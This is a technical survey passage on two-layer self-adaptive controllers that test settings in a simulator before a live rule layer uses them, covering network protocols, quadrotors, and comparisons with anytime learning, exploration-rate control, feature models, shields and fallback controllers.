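A communication protocol defines how devices in a network exchange messages. Its adjustable parameters include how long a device waits before resending a lost message and how many connections it keeps open. Most installations use fixed values, much as most junctions use fixed signal plans. *Dynamic Control of Network Protocols* (Tomforde, Cakar and Hähner, 2009) proposed giving each device, or node, its own two-layer controller to adjust these values at run time. The group calls this organic network control.

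The first application was BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users who are still downloading (peers) get pieces of a large file from each other and from users who already have the whole file (seeds). The second was R-BCast, a protocol for sending messages to every node in a mobile network.

| | BitTorrent | R-BCast |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Numbers of peers and seeds, upload and download speeds | Positions of nearby nodes, own direction of movement |
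| Action | A set of protocol parameters | Values for six parameters |
| Reward | Amount of data downloaded, or download time | Messages received per message forwarded |

The controller doesn't change the protocol's logic, so a node with a controller can still communicate with nodes without one. For each new protocol, an engineer has to define the situation and the reward and supply a simulation model. The offline layer uses NS-2, a standard network simulator that includes many common protocols, but new or proprietary protocols often have no ready-made model.

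As in the traffic controller, the live layer does not create new settings. If no rule matches, it copies the nearest one, but it gives the copy a new range of standard size around the current situation instead of widening the old range. This avoids one drawback of widened rules, which also cover all the untested situations in between. Tomforde and colleagues write that the live layer therefore uses only tested actions. The simulator did test the settings, but for a different situation, and the paper describes no counterpart to the capacity check at junctions.

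A new controller starts with one rule, which contains the protocol's standard settings. Its first stopgap is therefore a configuration people already use, which is safer than an arbitrary one.

Limited computing power is a bigger problem on network devices than at a junction. The search runs on the same device as the protocol, so the offline layer has to schedule it around the device's other work. Small battery-powered sensors may not be able to run it at all. Tomforde and colleagues suggested that such nodes could estimate settings from known settings for similar situations or receive updates from a service on other nodes. Neighbours could also share their results to avoid repeating searches.

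The concept paper reports an improvement of up to 20% for BitTorrent, a figure taken from *Towards an Organic Network Control System* (Tomforde, Steffen and colleagues, 2009), the first full description of the system. The concept paper gives no average improvement.

### Broadcasting among moving nodes

A year later, Tomforde, Hurling and Hähner published a fuller evaluation with R-BCast in *Dynamic Control of Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks* (2010). In a mobile ad-hoc network, devices pass on each other's messages without a fixed base station. A broadcast should reach every device, but the devices move, so their neighbours keep changing. R-BCast stores recent messages in a buffer to make delivery more reliable.

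The controller sets six of its parameters:

- the longest delay before a node forwards a message
- the interval between "hello" messages, which show that a node is in range
- the random variation in that interval
- the number of missing hellos after which a neighbour counts as gone
- two values for the messages that report missing packets: how many of them a node stores, and the minimum difference between them

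To describe the situation, the live layer draws six circles around the node, with radii from 50 to 500 metres. It divides the area into 93 sectors and counts the neighbours in each. A node can typically send messages up to 250 metres, but its signals can interfere with others up to 500 metres away.

The same 93 counts will hardly ever occur twice. The experiment had 100 nodes in a square kilometre, so if they were spread evenly, a node in the middle would have about 78 others within 500 metres. The live layer therefore needs a measure of how similar two situations are. It first removes differences that are due only to rotation or reflection, then calculates

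δ(A, B) = Σ (A − B)² / r

A and B are the numbers of neighbours in the same sector in the two situations, r is the radius of the sector's circle in metres, and the sum covers all sectors. If two situations differ only by one extra neighbour, the distance between them is 0.02 when that neighbour is within 50 metres and 0.002 when it is in the outermost ring.

The usual ways to judge a broadcast protocol are the share of nodes a message reaches and how long it takes, but a single node can measure neither. The controller uses a local substitute instead:

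reward = messages received / messages forwarded

The reward is the number of messages received divided by the number forwarded, both counted for the node and its neighbours over a fixed period. This encourages nodes to avoid unnecessary forwarding, but the reward can also rise when fewer messages are delivered. If the nodes forward 1,000 messages and receive 900, the reward is 0.9. If they forward only 500 and receive 480, it rises to 0.96, although deliveries have fallen by almost half. In the experiment, however, the nodes forwarded slightly fewer messages and received more.

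For each search, the offline layer places simulated neighbours at random within the observed sectors. Its genetic algorithm keeps 15 sets of parameters and breeds seven new ones per round.

The mobile network was simulated in MASON, a different simulator from the one in the offline layer. Tomforde and colleagues chose two simulators because a controller in the real world could not have an exact copy of its surroundings. They compared controlled nodes with nodes that kept the protocol's standard, hand-optimised settings. The figures are averages over three runs, each lasting 10,000 simulated seconds and containing 17,400 broadcasts.

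| | Reward, standard settings | Reward, controlled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One selected node | 0.8270 | 0.8991 | 8.71% |
| Whole network | 0.8760 | 0.9456 | 7.94% |

Using two simulators makes this a better test of the offline layer than the Hamburg experiments, in which AIMSUN both represented the street and tested the plans. The controller improved on the standard settings even though its simulator was not a copy of the network. But the paper does not measure how much the two simulators differ, and it includes no run with the same simulator for both the network and the offline tests, so the mismatch's effect on performance is unknown.

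The experiment provides less evidence about safety during learning, because the learner trained for ten complete runs, or almost 28 simulated hours, before the measured runs. Unlike Prothmann's first-day results, these leave out the early period, when a learner has few rules and relies most on stopgaps. The training also gave the live layer plenty of time to correct the simulator's errors, so live correction may have contributed as much to the gain as good simulation did.

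Like Prothmann, the researchers did not compare their controller with fixed settings found by the same search, so it is unclear how much of the 8% comes from adapting to each situation.

Unlike XCS-T, the live layer in this experiment sometimes tried a rule that did not have the best prediction. About 1,800 seconds into the simulation, the selected node tried one that performed slightly worse than the standard settings. Tomforde and colleagues accept such setbacks as a necessary part of learning. Trying other rules lets the live layer detect when the simulator has underrated one, which XCS-T often cannot do. The risk is smaller than in ordinary XCS because the layer chooses only among settings that did well in a simulation. However, Tomforde and colleagues describe only this setback and do not say how bad the worst one was.

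During the runs, the selected node also had no other node within range for about six minutes, which is the kind of disturbance the scheme is meant for. Its reward fell to zero with either configuration. The controller had lengthened the node's delays, so the node could receive more of the older messages when it came back into range, and it recovered faster than with the standard settings.

Neighbouring nodes make a rule's reward harder to estimate here than at a single junction, because every node runs its own learner and its reward includes its neighbours' messages. The reward therefore depends partly on the neighbours' settings at the time, which are not part of the measured situation. A simulation that gives the neighbours different settings can produce a wrong estimate even if it models the radio signals perfectly. The gain across the network was nearly as large as the selected node's,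 so on the whole the nodes did not benefit at each other's expense.

The group later studied sensor networks in *Adaptive Control of Wireless Sensor Networks* (2010) and cooperation between nodes in *Cooperative Self-optimisation of Network Protocol Parameters at Runtime*.

### Steady and sudden changes in the best setting

All these controllers reuse a rule in situations similar to the one it was made for. In *Restricted on-line learning in real-world systems* (2011), Tomforde and colleagues investigated which kinds of technical systems suit this design. They replaced the application with mathematical functions. With these, researchers can know the exact best setting for every situation, which is rarely possible for a junction or a network.

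The design reportedly works well if suitable settings are "steadily representable" as functions of the situation, even with noise. "Steadily" probably means "continuously" here, since German uses the same word, *stetig*, for both. If the function is continuous, a small enough change in the situation changes the best setting only slightly.

Suppose, for example, that a single number describes the situation in each of two systems, and the loss from a setting is the square of its distance from the best one. In both, the offline layer finds the best setting for situation 48, and the live layer uses it for situations from 42 to 54. In the steady system, the best setting is always half the situation's value. In the other, it is 20 for situations below 50 and 60 for situations of 50 or more.

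| Situation | Best setting, steady system | Loss from reusing 24 | Best setting, system with a jump | Loss from reusing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 21 | 9 | 20 | 0 |
| 48 | 24 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 | 60 | 1,600 |
| 54 | 27 | 9 | 60 | 1,600 |

In the steady system, halving the rule's range reduces the largest loss from 9 to 2.25. In the system with a jump, a narrower range covers fewer of the situations beyond 50, but the loss in those situations is still 1,600.

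The live layer cannot repair such a rule, because the rule has only one prediction for its whole range. If all situations from 42 to 54 are equally common, the predicted loss fluctuates around 533, which is far too high for situations below the jump and far too low for those above it. Splitting the range at 50 would avoid the problem, but XCS-T has no operation for this. The layer also won't request a search for situation 52, because a rule already matches it.

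A second rule helps only partly. Suppose the offline layer later finds setting 60 for situation 55, and the new rule covers situations from 49 to 61. Both rules then match situations between 49 and 54. After a few bad results there, the live layer stops using the old rule in the overlap. It still uses that rule below 49, where the loss is zero, so the rule's predicted loss falls until the live layer chooses it in the overlap again.

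Noise does less damage than a jump, because repeated corrections average out most of the noise. Averaging does not help with a jump, because no single prediction is right on both sides of it.

The harm depends mainly on how much the best setting changes within the range of one rule, so continuity alone does not prevent it. If the best setting climbed from 20 to 60 between situations 49.5 and 50.5, the function would be continuous, but the harm would be almost the same as with a sudden jump.

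How badly the old setting performs after a small change also matters. Suppose a node waits 50 milliseconds for a reply before resending a message, and replies take 48 milliseconds. As the network gets busier, replies take 54 milliseconds. The best waiting time has risen only slightly, but a node that still waits 50 milliseconds now sends every message twice, which makes the network even busier.

Conversely, a jump in the best setting can be almost harmless. Suppose two phase orders at a junction both cause a delay of 20 seconds at a certain level of traffic. With each further step in traffic, the delay rises by 0.1 seconds under the first order and falls by 0.1 seconds under the second. The best order switches abruptly at this level, but four steps later the delay under the first order is only 0.8 seconds longer than under the second.

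The steadiness condition is therefore a useful but inexact guide. Before releasing a rule, the offline layer could also simulate the rule's setting at the edges of its range. With one measured value, this would take two extra simulations. The ranges at K3 cover ten flows and so have 1,024 corners, too many to test for every rule. However, a single run with every flow at its upper limit would reveal most plans that fail in heavier traffic.

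### Quadrotors

Robots seem an obvious use for the scheme because a robot that tries untested behaviour can crash. Von Mammen, Tomforde and Hähner (2016) applied the scheme to quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors, in *An Organic Computing Approach to Self-Organizing Robot Ensembles*. They tested parts of it in separate projects, only one of which involved a real flight.

In that flight, a quadrotor wound a rope around the four lines supporting a tent pole. A computer controlled it by radio using a few hand-written rules, without the offline layer. The quadrotor turned right until its camera found a coloured marker on one of the lines, then flew towards it. When it was less than a metre away, it drifted left until the marker was out of view, then looked for the next one. The researchers suggest that a classifier system could later choose among such rules and compensate for the quirks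 of a particular aircraft, such as unevenly powered motors.

A separate experiment tested the offline layer with two or four simulated quadrotors that cleaned the walls of a building. The walls were divided into cells of two by two metres, and each quadrotor could see six cells at a time. It could clean a cell, move to a neighbouring position or return to its base to recharge. An evolutionary search generated small programs that chose among these actions. It tested the programs in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and penalised them for leftover dirt and low batteries.

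One of the best programs cleaned row by row from right to left. When it reached the edge of the wall, it returned to its base and started again. It was significantly faster than two programs the researchers had written by hand, one that chose dirty cells at random and the other that moved towards dirtier areas.

The search also shows how the choice of test affects the result. A battery lasted up to 1,200 seconds, and in the first phase the quadrotors could avoid landing. The researchers extended the time limit to 1,500 seconds for the second phase, so every quadrotor had to land at least once. Two of the ten programs carried over from the first phase did not finish any of the new simulations. The paper does not explain why they failed, but tests in which a program never has to land do not show whether it can.

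The search's handling of low batteries would also be too lenient for real quadrotors, which fall when their batteries run out. In the general design, new behaviour must satisfy every safety constraint in the simulation before it reaches the live layer. In the cleaning experiment, however, a low battery only added to the penalty, so a program could make up for it by cleaning more cells. A separate mechanism that forces the quadrotor to land in time would protect it better, like the safety mechanisms built into a traffic light.

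The simulator and the real quadrotors accept the same commands, so the evolved programs could run on the aircraft without changes, but they might not work well there. For example, the simulation gave each cell a known level of dirt, whereas a real quadrotor would have to estimate it from a camera image in changing light. Von Mammen and colleagues say the next step is to connect the layers and move them to real robots.

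If a behaviour requires robots to coordinate, all of them have to adopt it, so the researchers propose sending the best program to the whole group. Any fault the simulator had missed in that program would then affect every robot at once, whereas a bad signal plan initially affects only one junction.

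## Other ways of limiting live exploration

Testing in a simulator is one way to keep a learner's mistakes away from a running system. Researchers have also tried correcting the simulator as conditions change, limiting how often a learner experiments, restricting it to permitted settings, and blocking harmful actions just before they take effect. The table compares these methods with the two-layer scheme.

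| Method | Check before an action goes live | What the check depends on | Response to an unforeseen situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer scheme | Simulated performance in similar traffic | The simulator and the measured flows | Uses the nearest suitable rule while a search runs |
| Anytime learning | Simulated performance in current conditions | A simulator with the right adjustable values | Keeps the old strategy while a search runs |
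| Managed exploration | None | Nothing | Usually tries more random actions |
| Feature model | Whether the developers permit the configuration | A complete list of features and constraints | Tries permitted configurations one by one |
| Shield | Whether the action breaks a safety rule | Correct safety rules | Blocks whatever the rules cover |
| Fallback controller | None, because it reacts to results | Reliable measurements and a sound fallback | Takes over when results become bad |

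### Anytime learning

The method most similar to the two-layer scheme is more than ten years older. Grefenstette and Ramsey (1992) proposed it in *An Approach to Anytime Learning* for robots and other agents in changing surroundings. The robot follows one strategy, a set of if-then rules, while a genetic algorithm tries out other strategies in a simulator. If the best of these beats the current strategy in the simulator, the robot adopts it. Meanwhile, a monitor compares the robot's surroundings with the simulator's assumptions and, when they differ, corrects the simulator and restarts the search.

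In *Combining Experience with Quantitative Models*, Grefenstette and Ramsey divide the work of building the simulator between the designer and the robot. The designer supplies what is known in advance, such as the robot's weight and sensors. Unknown quantities, such as the friction of the floor or the speed of other robots, become adjustable values with a plausible range, and the robot sets them from experience. The robot therefore cannot correct anything the designer wrongly treated as fixed.

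*Anytime Learning* (Breitsameter, 2018) describes the first test, a simulated game of cat and mouse in which one agent had to follow another without coming so close that it fled. The target's speed changed during the game. A learner with a monitor competed against one without a monitor, whose simulator kept its original settings. The learner with the monitor did better most of the time, but worse just after each change, when it had to start learning again. Because both learners used a simulator, the experiment shows the value of updating the simulator but, like Prothmann's experiments, does not show how much harm the simulator prevented.

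The monitor in Ramsey and Grefenstette's *Case-Based Anytime Learning* detects a change by taking the 50 latest measurements of the target's speed and turns and testing whether the mean or variance of either differs from the simulator's value. If each of these four tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, about 19% of checks would restart the search needlessly.

In one experiment, unnecessary restarts impaired learning. The target's size, which has no effect on the task, changed every 50 episodes, while its speed and turns changed only every 150, so the search kept restarting before it had made much progress.

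The later version stores the best strategies from past conditions so that it doesn't have to start from nothing. After a restart, half of the new population comes from up to five similar past cases and a quarter from the population just before the change. The rest is split equally between general-purpose strategies and random ones, which the robot uses only if they win in the simulator.

Across 30 periods that alternated between fast and sharply turning targets, this memory almost always brought a statistically significant gain. It also helped when conditions were similar, but not identical, to earlier ones. It helped little when the target became both fast and sharply turning, even though the learner had experienced each condition separately. The same difficulty could arise at a junction when familiar traffic flows occur in a new combination.

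Prothmann sees two main differences between anytime learning and his own two-layer scheme. Anytime learning handles errors in the simulator by recalibrating it, which he considers tedious at run time, whereas his live layer corrects small errors in the rules' scores. Anytime learning also replaces its active strategy, so it has to learn again when old conditions return. This second criticism applies less to the version with a memory, but that version uses old strategies only as starting points for a new search, while the two-layer scheme can apply a stored rule at once.

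This is a clear advantage at a junction. In the test of activation intervals, the live layer changed the signal plan about every six minutes with the recommended setting. A simulation-based search takes several minutes, so anytime learning would spend much of its time running a plan made for earlier traffic. Ramsey and Grefenstette acknowledge that their method needs conditions to change slowly compared with the speed of learning.

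The two-layer scheme also deals better with a strategy that the simulator overrates. Anytime learning compares strategies only in the simulator, so an overrated one can stay in use however badly it performs. XCS-T lowers its estimate of an overrated plan after each use and switches to another if one matches. Grefenstette and Ramsey suggested that the monitor could also compare expected and actual performance, but as Breitsameter points out, a drop in performance does not prove that the simulator needs correcting.

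On this evidence, correcting the simulator is a smaller advantage than it seems. In the cat-and-mouse experiments, the monitor measured the target's speed and turns directly and corrected the simulator to match. The two-layer scheme does much the same when it sets its simulator to the measured flows. Neither set of experiments tested whether a learner could correct a wrong model of how vehicles or robots move. When Grefenstette and Ramsey described the division of work with the designer, they had tested anytime learning only in simulation.

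### Limiting the number of random trials

In managed exploration, the learner tries random actions on the live system, without a simulator, but adjusts how often it does so. Hansmeier's doctoral thesis, *XCS for Self-awareness in Autonomous Computing Systems* (Paderborn, 2023), compares four ways of adjusting this rate. XCS researchers usually let the learner explore in half of all trials and report only its performance in the other half. Hansmeier considers this unrealistic for a system in service, so his results include the exploratory trials.

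The easiest method to set up uses the local error. For each situation, XCS calculates the chance of a random action as

chance of exploring = min(1, G × E)

Here E is the average prediction error of the matching rules, as a share of the range of possible payoffs, and G is a fixed gain. With a gain of 3, XCS explores 30% of the time when the error is 10%, and always explores when the error is above a third. The global error method uses the same formula with the recent average error over all situations.

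The meta-rules method alternates between blocks of exploratory and normal trials, and runs longer normal blocks while these do at least as well. The HECS method gradually raises the exploration rate as predictions become less accurate and lowers it as they improve. It can also switch to exploring when a long attempt brings no reward.

Hansmeier tested the methods on standard puzzles. In the 11-bit puzzle, three bits give the position of one of the other eight, and XCS has to name the value of that bit. The 20-bit puzzle is a harder version. XCS also had to find the goal in two mazes, where the shortest paths averaged 3.5 and 9.5 steps. A program tuned each method for each puzzle, and Hansmeier then averaged the results over 50 runs.

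| Puzzle | Local error | Global error | Meta-rules | HECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-bit puzzle, share correct | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| 20-bit puzzle, share correct | 0.639 | 0.653 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| Short maze, steps | 7.02 | 4.78 | 4.30 | 4.25 |
| Long maze, steps | 81.61 | 14.85 | 19.67 | 14.62 |

These scores are a poor measure of harm during learning, because the last quarter of each run counts eight times as much as the first. For roughly the first 5,000 of 30,000 trials in the 11-bit puzzle, HECS and the global error method explored almost constantly and so did little better than guessing. Junction K3 makes about 325 decisions a day, so 5,000 random trials there would take about 15 days. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the puzzle and the junction are different problems.

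The local error method adapted best when only part of the problem changed. After 30,000 trials of the 11-bit puzzle, Hansmeier changed how two position bits worked, which made half the learned rules wrong. The local error method raised its exploration rate to just over 50%, close to the share of situations affected. The other methods explored more and lost more accuracy.

It failed in the long maze, where it took about 82 steps. XCS received a reward only at the goal, so its early predictions of zero were accurate in places far from the goal, and it hardly explored them. This weakness would matter less at a junction, where the live layer measures a delay after every plan.

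A poor choice of settings can be much worse. When Hansmeier looked for one setting per method that would suit all four puzzles, the global error method scored 0.503 on the 20-bit puzzle, about the same as guessing. Its gain was 9.5, so it always explored when the average error was above about a tenth of the payoff range, and the error stayed above that level throughout the run. A junction with a similar problem would keep running random plans.

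None of these methods checks an action before using it, and the error-based ones usually take more random actions when conditions change. The two-layer scheme tries actions in the simulator instead, which is much safer for road users, but it can miss a good action if the simulator underestimates its benefit.

The two-layer scheme could still use the local error to trigger a new search when a matching rule predicts badly, which it currently has no way to do.

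### Exploring only permitted configurations

Another way to reduce bad trials is to tell the learner which configurations are valid. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) does this with a feature model, a tree of the functions a system can switch on or off. The model marks some features as mandatory and others as optional, and lists the constraints between features.

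The example is a web application that must respond within 500 milliseconds. It always logs data at a minimum, medium or maximum level, and can also offer search and recommendations. Recommendations require at least medium logging. If only one logging level is active at a time, the model permits 13 configurations.

Suppose that only search with minimum logging is fast enough when more than 1,000 people use the application. A learner that tries permitted configurations at random might find the right one on its sixth attempt. Metzger and colleagues' learner explores related features together, so it changes the search and recommendation settings before it moves to another part of the tree. It succeeds on the fifth attempt, or on the fourth if it starts with the feature that appears in the most configurations. Metzger and colleagues chose the example to show the benefit, and each failed attempt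 would still slow down the live application.

They then tested the method on data from four real systems: two databases, a compiler and a program that manages a cloud data centre. The systems had between 344 and 2,560 configurations. Using the structure of the feature model made learning 7.2% faster on average than random exploration.

The average improvement is a small gain for safety. In the cloud system, random exploration tried 174 of the 344 configurations. If the average improvement applied there, the learner would still need about 161 trials.

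The feature model helped much more after developers had changed the software. The learner compared the old and new models, dropped configurations that no longer existed and tried new ones first. It also preferred features that had appeared in successful configurations. This made learning 64.6% faster on average. In the cloud system, the faster learning reduced energy use by 12.0% and migrations of virtual machines between computers by 74.3%.

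The method guarantees only that the learner stays within the permitted configurations, provided the model is correct. A permitted configuration can still perform badly; for example, Metzger and colleagues mention that switching on every optional feature could overload a system. The model also does not show changes inside a feature, so a faulty new version of the search function would look the same as the old one.

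For traffic lights, an engineer's limits on phases and green times do a similar job. The offline layer also estimates the delay under each plan within those limits. A feature model is more useful where no good simulator exists, but it could also help the offline layer after roadworks. If a junction gained a new phase, the search could start with plans that used it and keep the parts of old plans that had worked.

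### Shields and forbidden rules

A shield checks each action just before the system carries it out. If the action is unsafe in the current state, the shield blocks it or substitutes a safe one. Hansmeier explains that this requires knowledge from outside the learner, because the learner can otherwise discover that an action is harmful only by trying it. Penalising risky results makes harmful actions less common but does not rule them out. Training with safe examples before the system goes into service does not rule them out either if the learner continues to explore afterwards.

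A method by Alshiekh and colleagues automatically constructs a shield from a formal statement of the safety requirements and a model of how the system moves from one state to another. The shield provably satisfies these requirements and interferes as little as possible, but the proof applies to the real system only if the model covers that system's behaviour.

Hansmeier proposes putting the safety rules inside XCS. A *forbidden classifier* looks like an ordinary rule but excludes its action instead of recommending it. In a maze, for example, one could exclude a step north whenever there is a rock to the north.

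Engineers write the forbidden rules before the system starts. When one matches the current situation, XCS rules out its action, even if other rules predict a high payoff for it. If too few actions remain, XCS creates a rule for another permitted action. XCS never deletes forbidden rules, and its genetic search never uses them as parents. XCS also discards a new rule if a single forbidden rule completely covers it.

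Hansmeier compared forbidden rules with an external shield in three mazes, where a robot had to reach its goal without hitting an obstacle. Whenever XCS chose a forbidden move, the shield gave it the lowest possible reward and made it choose again. Both methods blocked the unsafe moves, so he compared how efficiently XCS learned rather than how often the robot collided. He repeated each experiment 100 times. With forbidden rules, XCS found a solution sooner, needed fewer rules and used less computing time than with the shield, where it had to learn the same prohibitions from low rewards.

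This protection also works in situations the learner has never encountered, as long as the rules cover them. However, engineers have to know the dangerous actions in advance and leave at least one action permitted in every situation. They can easily write such rules for a robot with eight possible moves, but for thousands of signal plans they would need a general test instead of a separate prohibition for each.

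XCS-T's capacity check already works like a shield for widened rules. Just before the junction would use a plan, the check rejects it if it cannot clear the measured traffic. The two-layer scheme does better than a shield alone because its simulator can also rank the plans that pass, which the check cannot do.

A shield can in turn protect against errors in the simulator, if it uses information independent of the simulator. In the earlier example, real drivers started more slowly than in the simulation, so a plan with too little green time passed the simulation test. A shield that used the measured discharge rate would reject that plan. Hansmeier notes that the two-layer scheme's safety check relies on the simulation being sufficiently accurate.

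### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller is a simple, familiar controller that takes over when the learner's results become unacceptable. At a junction, this could be the existing field plan. A fallback controller does not need to predict how a new plan will perform, so it can limit the damage from errors that both the simulator and a shield have missed, but it acts only after the harm has begun.

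Suppose a new plan serves 514 vehicles an hour on a lane where 600 arrive. The queue grows by about 86 vehicles an hour. If the fallback takes over once the queue has grown by ten vehicles, the bad plan will have run for about seven minutes. A field plan that can serve 771 vehicles an hour then clears those ten vehicles in three and a half minutes.

The city would have to choose the limit carefully. If it is too low, a chance group of vehicles triggers the fallback, and the junction rarely uses what it has learned. If it is too high, the queue may already block the next junction when the fallback starts. The system also has to measure the queue, which stop-line detectors alone cannot do.

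The default plan in XCS-T does not serve as a fallback for bad results, because a long measured delay does not trigger it. Adding such a fallback would improve the scheme, especially when only one rule matches.

### Keeping the simulator in step with the junction

The offline layer's simulator receives new flows at the start of each search, but no data on the vehicles already waiting. A digital twin in the stricter sense, a simulator kept synchronized with the running system, would also copy the current queues. Anytime learning's monitor was an early step in this direction, but it updated only a few values.

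The queues can change which plan is best. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour arrive on a lane and 20 are already waiting. A plan that serves 617 an hour could handle the arrivals but would take about 70 minutes to clear the queue. A plan that serves 771 an hour would take seven minutes. A simulation that starts with an empty road cannot show this difference, so the first plan may score better there because it leaves more green time for another lane.

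This would make a test more realistic for the present moment, but the result would be harder to reuse. XCS-T stores plans by traffic flow alone. If the twin found a plan that cleared a long queue well, the live layer might apply it later, when the flows were the same but nobody was waiting. To avoid this, the rules would need ranges for queue lengths as well as flows. K3 already has to match ten flows, and adding a queue length for each would double the number of conditions. Fewer rules would match, so the junction would need more searches and more stopgaps.

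A twin could instead test a stored rule again just before the junction used it. One simulation is much faster than a full search, and the simulation could start from the current queues without changing how XCS-T stores its rules. The test could catch a widened rule that passed the capacity check but would cause long delays. It would depend on the twin's model of driver behaviour, so a shield based on measured discharge rates and a fallback based on measured queues would still be useful.
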